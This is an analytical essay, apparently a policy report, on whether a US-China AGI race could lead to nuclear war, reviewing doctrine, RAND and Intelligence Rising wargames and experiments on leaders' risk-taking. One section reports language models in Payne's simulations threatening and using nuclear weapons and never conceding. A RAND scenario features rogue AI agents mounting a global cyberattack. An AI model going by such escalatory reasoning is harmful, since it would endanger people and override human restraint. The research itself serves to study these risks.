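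The case that China is pursuing AGI has become stronger. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* cites local AGI projects that began in 2020 and Xi's call in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. It treats adoption and advanced research as two parts of one policy, in which adoption brings in money and political support and research makes China less dependent on foreigners. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds it increasingly hard to maintain that China sees AI only as an economic tool. It quotes China's five-year plan of March 2026, which calls for exploring "pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence".

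Translation makes Chinese strategists' views harder to judge, because *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a much less dramatic idea. According to ChinaTalk, it was safe to assume the second meaning in 2017, but it no longer is.

The plan is evidence that China is pursuing AGI, but it doesn't clearly show a belief that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else. Chinese military writers do expect AI to transform war. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, predicted a "profound military revolution". But the PLA speaks of "overtaking on a curve", as a driver passes the car ahead at a bend, and has set 2035 as an important milestone for modernising its forces. A military that expects to catch up during the transition has less reason to launch a desperate attack.

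Chinese experts also seem less worried than many Americans about losing control of AI, the danger that might give both countries a reason to slow down. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says proposals based on loss-of-control scenarios are unlikely to gain support in China. It says cooperation against criminals and terrorists is more promising.

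Chinese beliefs about AGI could change quickly if an American company demonstrated something astonishing. In December 2025, Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, was relieved that China's government did not seem convinced about AGI. But he warned that the later a country becomes convinced, the worse off it will be.

### Sabotage and dominance seen from Beijing

Chinese responses to MAIM, or to the plans of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, are hard to find, but related writing gives some idea of what they might be.

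One author in Su and Yuan's collection says the United States sees AI as winner-takes-all. In this account, Americans believe that once a technological "generation gap" opens, the stronger country will keep extending its lead and will very probably blackmail the weaker one or attack it by surprise. The author says this is why Washington cares so much about staying ahead. Aschenbrenner's essay would look like confirmation of this account, and Amodei's coalition of democracies would fit the white paper's complaint about American efforts to provoke "bloc confrontation".

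Old grievances would also make it harder for China to trust Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference. Li recalls that in the early 1990s China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site. The United States had indicated that it would host Chinese scientists in Nevada in return, then refused. He writes that Chinese organisers then worried constantly that Washington would obstruct such exchanges again. If a cancelled visit can do lasting damage to trust, it will be very hard to persuade China to believe a promise not to exploit superintelligence.

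Jiang proposes that the two countries promise not to hack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks or corrupt their data. This would not forbid the attacks on commercial data centres that MAIM relies on. But Jiang notes that nuclear command networks may include civilian equipment and other systems with more than one purpose, so an intruder might not know what a given computer was for. China's security ministry accuses the US National Security Agency of attacks since 2022 on the service that keeps the country's official time. Chinese officials who found American malware in an AI project would therefore have at least as much reason as Americans to fear for their nuclear networks.

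### How a Taiwan war might lead to Chinese first use

None of this shows when China might break its no-first-use pledge. The closest study is *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold* (Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2024), the fourth volume of RAND's *Denial Without Disaster* series. It examines how American long-range strikes might lead China to use nuclear weapons first during a hypothetical war over Taiwan in about 2030. It does not consider an AGI race, and the 17 pathways it describes are possibilities, not predictions.

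| Type of pathway | RAND's pathways | How AI competition might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Operational use | A specific military effect; making up for conventional inferiority | AI helps American forces win quickly |
| Desperation and retaliation | Gambling for resurrection; damage limitation; use it or lose it; shaping the postwar situation; ending the war; domestic political signalling | China believes AI has found its launchers |
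| Misperception | Different views of how the United States plans to win, or of which American forces are involved | China mistakes a limited campaign for an attempt to disarm it |
| Entanglement | Technological, geographic or operational overlap between nuclear and conventional forces | Malware reaches a network that also carries nuclear orders |
| Accident | Human error; technical malfunction | An AI warning system raises a false alarm |
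| Third parties | Another country or group draws the two into nuclear war, intentionally or not | Someone else's AI-assisted hack looks American |

*The pathways come from Geist and colleagues. The last column is illustrative.*

Chinese writing gives some support to two of these links. An author in Su and Yuan's collection expects that the prospect of losing an AI-driven war would tempt states in general, not China specifically, to use tactical nuclear weapons. This is close to RAND's pathway of making up for conventional inferiority. The writers who worry about tracking and cyberattack describe the beliefs that would make "use it or lose it" plausible.

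Geist and colleagues start from the assessment that China already has a secure second strike, but Li writes that Chinese research has found China's ability to retaliate to be limited. Wu's model stops at 2010, so it cannot settle the disagreement. If American planners think China's forces are safe and Chinese leaders think they are not, the Americans may order strikes that they consider harmless to China's deterrent but that Chinese leaders see as the start of a disarming attack.

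RAND considers the choice of targets the most influential factor that the United States controls. American commanders may have to give up some military advantage to avoid escalation, for example by not attacking a missile base or command post that also serves nuclear forces. Jiang similarly wants both countries to work out how to recognise and avoid the parts of each other's command networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Each would have to reveal something about where those parts are, which would be difficult for China because it has long depended on concealment.

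## What happens when the crisis is played out in exercises and simulations?

RAND's analysts worked out their 17 pathways to Chinese nuclear use on paper, whereas players in an exercise have to make decisions with poor information and little time. Such exercises are the closest anyone has come to observing how leaders would respond to a rival that is about to reach AGI.

### RAND's crisis meetings

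One of RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports covers the Two Moonshots exercise, in which players learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for support. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The players hear options from their staffs and recommend a course of action to the president.

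RAND ran the exercise six times. Every player took the role of an adviser to the American president, so no run showed how China would respond. RAND's summary doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The players discussed investing in AI, relaxing energy rules, giving companies access to government data, countering China's programme, and seeking an understanding with Beijing.

Their advice varied with what they believed about AGI. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. The size of the advantage they expected also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China less stable. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an agreement with China. This fits Burdette and Demelash's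 account of how expectations lead to risky action. But RAND did not assign these beliefs, so it is unclear whether expecting a first-mover advantage made players hawkish or hawkish players were more inclined to expect one.

The players also defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought they had. A real president's advisers could easily discover the same disagreement in the middle of a crisis. The players wanted the government to be able to check a company's claims quickly and judge whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

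RAND used a similar format for Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated committee of senior American officials responds to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Above all, the players needed to know who was responsible. No rival is nearing AGI in this scenario, but a government that mistook such an attack for a rival's sabotage might retaliate against an innocent country.

RAND's two-player game Breakwater dates from April 2026. RAND does not seem to have published any results from it.

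### Intelligence Rising

A much larger set of games comes from Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing before the current AI boom. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams representing the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies.

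Each turn covers two years. A team divides its research effort among AI technologies and takes up to two policy actions. The rules don't limit what players can attempt, so they can use nuclear weapons. A team can keep its research or its actions secret. Its scores for money and for soft, military and cyber power help determine whether an action works, and the facilitator judges the rest, often with dice. The most advanced technology is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI and would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

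Gruetzemacher and his colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and that in "a few games" somebody used nuclear weapons. They give no exact counts. Their example of such an attack is a cyber operation, so "attack" does not always mean war. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to seize Taiwan's main chip factories.

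Theft of AI models or algorithms was one of the most common events, and teams often discovered too late that they had neglected security. The facilitators found military build-ups less destabilising than growing cyber power, perhaps because teams could build up cyber power in secret. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI a chance to delay for safety reasons. No team took it, although many players knew about the dangers.

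After running these games, the facilitators worried more about a direct war over AI. They think the trailing state feels justified in attacking if no treaty will protect its independence once the winner deploys its system. They recommend that democratic and authoritarian governments promise in advance to let each other survive, whoever wins. This resembles the noninterference that Leopold Aschenbrenner would offer China, except that both sides would agree while either could still lose. The facilitators, who describe themselves as committed to Western values, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement.

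Burdette and Demelash expect the leader to be more likely to attack, whereas in Intelligence Rising the attacker was usually the runner-up. The two don't really conflict, because the game generally ends when a team deploys transformative AI, before any player can defend a monopoly on it.

### What the facilitators put into the game

Some of these results come partly from the rules. Companies raced ahead by default unless governments acted early, which helps explain why governments usually fell behind. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each one privately whether it wanted to cheat, and at least one usually did. Real officials would have to think of cheating without being prompted and find people willing to carry it out.

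A moderator can also decide that one event makes another more likely. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. That judgement may be sensible, but it came from the moderator, not from a decision by the Chinese team.

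The evidence from Intelligence Rising also depends on the memories of the three facilitators who reviewed the games. They had helped design the games and had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43. A game that ended in nuclear war is probably easier to remember than one that ended in compromise.

The players came mostly from groups already interested in AI. Of the games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Many players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' finding that the Chinese team tended to take AI safety seriously therefore mostly reflects what Western players expect of China.

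### Payne's language models

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models, which are much cheaper and can generate a written explanation of every move. In an early experiment published by HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has 1,944 warheads and better technology, and the other has 347 warheads and a larger army. The ratio of warheads happens to be close to that between the American and Chinese stockpiles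 today.

Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the other's move, announce an intention and choose an action, which can differ from what they announced. They choose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. A nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that makes it one to three steps more violent, and the opponent doesn't learn that it was an accident.

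The scoring favours escalation. The side that takes the more violent action gains "territory" in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but the score doesn't count civilian deaths. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. The scoring partly explains this, because a model that conceded when its opponent did not would lose territory.

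The same problem affects Payne's finding that nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. A human leader might back down to save a city, but this game put little at stake except territory.

### Which 95 percent?

Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reported that at least one tactical nuclear weapon was used in 95 percent of Payne's games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), published by Payne's own university, King's College London, gave the same figure for signalling, which is much milder than use and includes announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

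In Payne's paper, both sides reached at least nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), and at least one side reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 20 games as well.

Because of the words "or went higher", the figure can include games in which a model only threatened to destroy cities, which Payne's ladder places above a tactical strike. Payne says models made such threats before any nuclear use three times. If there were no others, at least 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent, included an actual nuclear strike, though accidents may have caused some of those strikes. The popular version of the figure may therefore be somewhat too high, but the models still used tactical nuclear weapons in most games.

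All-out nuclear war was much rarer.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical level | Threat to destroy cities | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

*Share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level or a higher one, from Payne. The figures for strategic war include accidents.*

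Models reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident made it more violent. So the tournament doesn't support the idea that these models usually choose to destroy an enemy's cities, though they threatened to do so in 76 percent of games.

### How much is this like an AGI race?

Two of Payne's seven scenarios involve a shift of power between a rising state and a declining one, which is a simple form of the commitment problem. Payne reports that models in every such game reasoned about the need to act before the balance shifted, and counts this as support for power transition theories.

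In its written reasoning, Claude attributes the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" to its instructions. A model repeating its prompt is weak evidence for a theory about states. In the scenarios, the losing state faces decline and humiliation, but its nuclear weapons still work. The scenarios also leave out the possibility that the rising state might soon be able to disarm the other, which is what makes AGI different.

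The first-strike scenario is closer to that fear. In it, the models are told that the enemy may launch a massive nuclear attack within 12 to 15 turns, and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Leaders who believed that a rival's AI was about to find their missiles might think similarly. However, the enemy in this scenario is already preparing to attack, so striking first would be preemptive rather than preventive. The models are also told that a first strike will probably work, which James Fearon thinks no real leader could know.

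The models responded to this prompt very differently. Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn of one game. Claude doubted the intelligence, began another game by choosing to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and eventually won.

None of Payne's scenarios includes an AI programme, and the list of actions doesn't include hacking a data centre, stealing a model or inspecting a rival's computers. Yet most of the argument over MAIM is about how governments would use those options before they considered missiles.

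Payne's finding about deadlines may be the most relevant to an AGI race. GPT-5.2 was cautious in the nine open-ended games, reaching the tactical level in 17 percent of those it played and losing every one against another model. In the 12 games with a deadline, it reached that level in all of those it played and won 75 percent of them. Its reasoning in one of them was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

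If people behave the same way, a firm date for a rival's AGI could be more dangerous than a vague one. That would count against Sarah Kreps's view that a long period of uncertainty is the main danger. But a game with a deadline stops there, while a country that lost an AGI race would still exist afterward, with its missiles and perhaps a chance to catch up. Intelligence Rising has a similar weakness, because its games lasted less than five hours on average and much of the fighting came near the end, when players had little reason to worry about later consequences.

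### Where does the models' escalation come from?

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher who has run similar experiments, said that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", according to The Decoder. LeMay was an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. Schneider's team suspects that the training data is the cause, because people write more about conflicts that escalate than about quiet settlements. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, also blame the texts that models learn from.

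In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suggest that the games themselves may be responsible for the escalation. The researchers, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models set their own goals and could propose any move. They avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

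They ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they can't say which difference mattered. Still, the result is interesting for an AGI race because a new goal had more effect than new weapons. A government that tells its officials to win the race may be closer to the third version than a government that tells them to keep the country safe.

### From games to real leaders

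A small sample limits what even a well-designed exercise can show. If an outcome has a 39 percent chance of happening in each run, there is still about a 1 in 20 chance that it never happens in six runs. So even if none of RAND's groups had recommended force, it could still be a common choice among similar players.

More runs would help only up to a point. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. In their Napoleonic games, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened, apparently repeating history. A model playing an American president might similarly repeat the Cold War, and it would have no past AGI crisis to draw on.

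Comparing models with people is one way to find such errors. Payne cites an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But the experts were also playing a game, and people in games are biased towards action because they expect something to happen. Nobody has data on how leaders behave once a nuclear war has begun. Human players may be better guides than models to how officials argue, but neither can show how a president would respond to a real warning of attack.

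Exercises are more useful for finding options and misunderstandings than for estimating the probability of war, because one run can be enough to reveal an option or a misunderstanding. If one group of officials can't agree on what AGI means, their government knows to settle the question before a crisis. If one group thinks of guaranteeing the loser's independence, diplomats can study the idea even if other groups rarely propose it. To estimate the probability of war, researchers would need many runs with the right people, realistic choices and stakes that frightened the participants. The roughly 25 exercises behind *AI 2027* have the same strengths and limits.

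League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a list. RAND could run a similar test on people, telling a randomly chosen half of its groups that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead and the other half that rivals would soon catch up. If the first half recommended more dangerous measures, that belief would be the likely cause. Six runs would be too few, since a couple of unusually hawkish groups could produce the same result by chance.

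## What do these analyses assume about leaders and about the point of nuclear use?

The players in RAND's exercises gave different advice because they believed different things about AGI. Real leaders also differ in what they want, how they react to a loss and whom they trust. Writers on the AGI race rarely say what kind of leader they assume, but their conclusions often depend on it. A leader might weigh what the country stands to gain and lose, gamble to avoid a loss, protect their own rule, act on bad advice, or not believe in AGI.

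### The calculating state

Most of the theory treats a country as one person with stable aims who picks the option with the highest expected value. Fearon's auction and the formal models of preventive attack both make this assumption. When a rival nears decisive AI, such a country attacks only if that would prevent more expected harm than it would cause. It will often do better by stealing the technology, bargaining or building more missiles.

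Uncertainty can keep this kind of state from attacking. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt: that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gives each a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, it sees a 12.5 percent chance of the worst outcome. At 80 percent each, the chance is 51 percent. Modest changes in several beliefs can therefore turn a tolerable danger into one that seems to justify an attack.

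The best evidence for this model is that governments have usually behaved as it predicts. The United States, for example, decided against attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964.

But a state doesn't always act as a single decision-maker. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out by then, but neither fully controlled his own forces. Rivals may also overestimate how unified a state is. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Chinese leaders could similarly mistake an American company's decision for the president's.

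### Gambling to avoid a loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people depart from this kind of calculation. They judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually the status quo. They tend to take risks to escape a large loss that seems certain, and they give small probabilities too much weight.

Suppose a leader who waits is certain to lose L points. An attack would either restore the status quo or lead to nuclear war, a loss of 100. A calculating leader accepts a risk of nuclear war of up to L percent. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory, a loss of x feels like x^0.88, and a probability p of a loss counts as

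w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

The leader attacks if w(p) is below (L/100)^0.88.

| Certain loss from waiting | Highest risk a calculating leader accepts | Highest risk under prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 30 | 30% | 33% |
| 60 | 60% | 76% |

*Invented losses. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponents from choices about modest sums of money, so the last column shows a direction more than a size.*

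Prospect theory therefore predicts that leaders will be reckless about only some losses. A leader who expects to lose some export markets would be slightly more cautious than the calculation justifies, while one who expects subjugation would be much less cautious. The difference depends on whether the loss seems certain, so a rival that leaves some hope of recovery makes a gamble less attractive.

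It also matters what leaders take as their reference point. If their state has only just gained a monopoly on AGI, they might see its end as a return to normal, but after a year they might have come to regard the monopoly as normal and its end as a loss. This would strengthen Burdette and Demelash's argument that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one.

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is a standard example of such a gamble. But leaders who thought that waiting was hopeless could also have reached that decision through ordinary calculation. Researchers can rarely separate the two explanations using historical cases, but they can in experiments, where they can change one number and keep the rest of the scenario the same.

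### Would people support a nuclear strike?

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 2,957 American adults recruited online, with nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. They read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win, then chose between continuing the war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner. The researchers varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the war continued, and whether the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. About 200 people saw each version.

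About one person in seven chose a nuclear strike when the article gave no figure for American deaths. When it predicted 40,000 American deaths, 50 percent supported killing 100,000 Iranians and 36 percent supported killing 2 million. More than 20 percent chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers.

One comparison tested prospect theory directly. A strike that cut soldiers' expected deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 won less support than one that cut them from 8,000 to zero, although both saved 8,000 soldiers. If leaders react the same way, a plan expected to end the danger from a rival's AI will appeal to them more than one that reduces the danger by the same amount but leaves some of it in place. That could favour large attacks over limited sabotage.

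Personality mattered a great deal. The researchers asked about eight attitudes that they associate with punishment, such as support for the death penalty. People who held at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people who held at most one. Republicans supported the smaller strike about twice as often as Democrats (44 percent against 21 percent), but among the most punitive people in each party the difference disappeared. Two presidents facing the same rival with the same intelligence reports might therefore make different choices, and a model that treats states as calculating actors cannot capture this.

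An earlier experiment found even more support. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), the political scientist Scott Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60 percent of the public approved of killing 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Almost as many approved of killing 2 million. Sagan and Valentino conclude in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* that Americans have not developed a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons. They also think public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering it, as quoted in Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*. The later experiment used a different sample, so the lower support it found doesn't show that opinion has changed.

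These results are weak evidence about an AGI race because the participants' choice put no American city at risk. People who would kill foreigners to save soldiers might not accept the destruction of Los Angeles to stop a Chinese AI project. The participants also bore no responsibility for what they chose.

Actual leaders have shown more restraint. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. The United States later lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. National security experts were also less aggressive than language models in the study that Payne cites. However, none of these leaders or experts thought that defeat would leave their country permanently at an enemy's mercy. This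 evidence suggests that leaders are more careful than the public in limited wars, but it can't show at what point they would use nuclear weapons.

### Leaders who protect their own rule

A leader may care more about staying in power than about the country's position. Suppose that, on a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100, a deal over AI would be a loss of 15 for China but would end its leader's rule, which the leader rates as a loss of 70. If an attack could prevent the deal, the leader would accept a 15 percent risk of nuclear war when judging for the country, but a 70 percent risk when judging only for themselves.

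Such a leader might give up a great deal of national power in exchange for personal security, so the terms of any offer are very important. Leopold Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference could satisfy a ruler who would reject Dario Amodei's limits on repression. AI could also threaten a ruler without threatening the country's missiles. Patell and Guest write that powerful AI might make expertly designed influence operations possible. A government that feared a revolution organised from abroad might feel cornered even if its submarines were safe.

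Saddam Hussein's behaviour in 1991 fits this account. Iraq had chemical warheads for its missiles but fired only conventional ones at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that commanders had orders to use the unconventional weapons if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. The American-led coalition stopped short of Baghdad, and Saddam stayed in power. He may have been saving his unconventional weapons for a threat to his regime, though fear of nuclear retaliation would also explain his restraint.

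Argentina's military government took a bigger risk in 1982 when, facing protests and an economic crisis, it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, which had nuclear weapons. It did not expect Britain to fight, and it fell after losing the war. Insecure rulers can thus start a conflict with a nuclear power, but these rulers misjudged the danger rather than knowingly accepting it.

### Bad advice and bad intelligence

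Leaders who want to avoid war can still choose it if their information is wrong. When a rival nears AI that would give it a decisive advantage, such a leader might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a clear example of the first mistake. American and British leaders justified this preventive war partly by citing weapons programmes that inspectors later found no longer existed.

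An organisation can also produce the warnings its leaders ask for. In the early 1980s, Moscow ordered Soviet intelligence officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, officers in London reported alarming signs that they themselves didn't believe, because Moscow expected such reports. An agency told to watch for an intelligence explosion could do the same, and the evidence would be much harder to check.

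Advisers can influence a decision without giving false information. Later in the survey in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, all participants could choose among the ground war, a strike killing 100,000 people and a strike killing 2 million, but the options they had seen earlier affected their answers. Total support for a nuclear attack rose from 27.6 to 40 percent among those who had first considered only the larger strike, but barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent, among those who had first considered only the smaller one.

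Some of that increase is unsurprising, since someone might accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million. But the order of the options seems to have added about eight points, the difference between the two groups' final answers. Many people who switched described the smaller strike as better than the alternative, and one called it "kind of like a bargain". *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* warns that advisers could manipulate leaders in this way, perhaps without meaning to. A president who had just rejected a plan to destroy all of China's data centres might see firing missiles at three of them as moderate.

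### Do American leaders believe in AGI?

A leader who doesn't believe in AGI has no reason to attack an AI project to prevent it, but may still compete hard for markets and military technology. Many public statements by American leaders are consistent with this position, although their language is often dramatic.

In June 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, said that robots and drones would make up the armies of the future. But he said the US would have won the AI race when "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). That means selling the chips and software that everyone else uses. A country could lose such a contest and keep its government, army and missiles. In July, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025).

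US officials' tone became more urgent in 2026. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a military AI strategy on 9 January. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest. *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reports both remarks.

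On 13 September, a day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, a reporter asked Trump whether it should. Trump said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said unnamed "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He seems to think the prize is enormous and the dangers are exaggerated. But he did not say AI would improve itself until it could disarm China, so these remarks don't show that he believes in a decisive strategic advantage.

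In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, describes a belief in Washington that the first country to reach AGI will use it to build superintelligence and rule the world, which he thinks is false. An opinion column from the Daily Caller News Foundation argues that neither the White House nor China's leadership believes in superintelligence the way the heads of AI companies do. The column infers this from policy and published documents, which may not reveal what leaders think in private.

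Leaders can also take AI seriously without expecting it to overturn nuclear deterrence. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that even China's pursuit of AI dominance would not be an existential threat, partly because the United States has nuclear weapons. A president who held this view might spend heavily on AI but would have little reason to risk a nuclear war over it.

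Chinese leaders can't be sure which of these beliefs guides American policy. If they take "whoever wins AI wins" literally, they may prepare for an American attempt at domination that Trump has not described and may not intend.

### What would end the disbelief?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) gives the fullest account of how a sceptical leader might come to take a nuclear risk. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence exposes a country to three dangers: its rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI.

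Policymakers' disbelief is one reason they doubt that a government would attack. Another is that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks like ordinary business.

An evident intelligence explosion could change this, and the precedent offered is the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even, but still ordered a naval blockade. He later said the missiles would have appeared to change the balance of power, and that appearances mattered. So a leader can accept a large nuclear risk over a shift in power that is partly symbolic.

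The precedent is weaker than it appears, because Kennedy accepted a risk of war but also tried to reduce it, choosing the blockade over an air strike and secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. He also had photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which he could show to allies and the public. A president who wanted to act against an intelligence explosion might have only a graph of research speed and conflicting expert opinions.

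This makes the word "evident" very important. Rendall and his colleagues think an intelligence explosion may already be starting, yet governments have not reacted as if they faced a decisive threat. Specialists may therefore see the evidence well before leaders do. If leaders accept it after a dramatic demonstration, they could go from indifference to alarm with little time left to negotiate.

The first atomic bomb offers a partial parallel. Despite his spies' reports, Stalin made the Soviet bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima, and he then raced to build it rather than attack. But he had four years to catch up, which the loser of a fast AI race might not have.

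Rendall and his colleagues note that disbelief may lower the risk of preventive war but also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), whom they quote, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. An official who reasoned this way about human extinction would probably be willing to take a large nuclear risk too.

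Rendall and his colleagues doubt that even the United States is racing consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government sure that the next few years would decide who ruled the world would probably not allow such sales.

### The main works compared

| Work | Who decides | What they believe about AI | Risk they accept | What triggers action | What stops escalation short of nuclear use |
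|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues | Governments weighing stakes against risk | It cannot reliably disarm a rival, though leaders may fear otherwise | More when the stake is vital | Mutual fear in a crisis | Secure forces on both sides |
| Burdette and Demelash | Leaders weighing the gains and costs of force | AGI could bring a large, lasting shift in power | Usually little | A chance to preserve a monopoly that seems worth the risk | Fear of general war |
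| Hendrycks and colleagues | States that put survival first | A rival's superintelligence threatens them whether or not the rival controls it | Enough for sabotage | AI research without human researchers | Agreed steps, remote data centres, a rival that backs down |
| Mazarr, for RAND | Governments open to reassurance | Progress is gradual and uneven | Little | A sudden breakthrough, real or imagined | Mutual promises, resilience, the ability to retaliate |
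| Frelinger and Mueller | Leaders who may become frightened or overconfident | The first to reach AGI may gain a lasting advantage | Depends on how bad waiting seems | A belief that force would help | Resilience and countermeasures |
| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | Chinese leaders who can see they have lost | Superintelligence is decisive, even against nuclear forces | Possibly a lot early on, little after an offer | The prospect of falling permanently behind | A generous deal backed by overwhelming power |
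| Katzke and Futerman | Governments that put survival first | Superintelligence is decisive | Enough for a serious danger of war | A rival's project nearing success | Verified restraint |
| Patell and Guest | A rival unsure of American intentions | It may give the United States a decisive advantage | Depends on the chance of being dominated | Too little trust in American restraint | Promises that would be costly or impossible to break |
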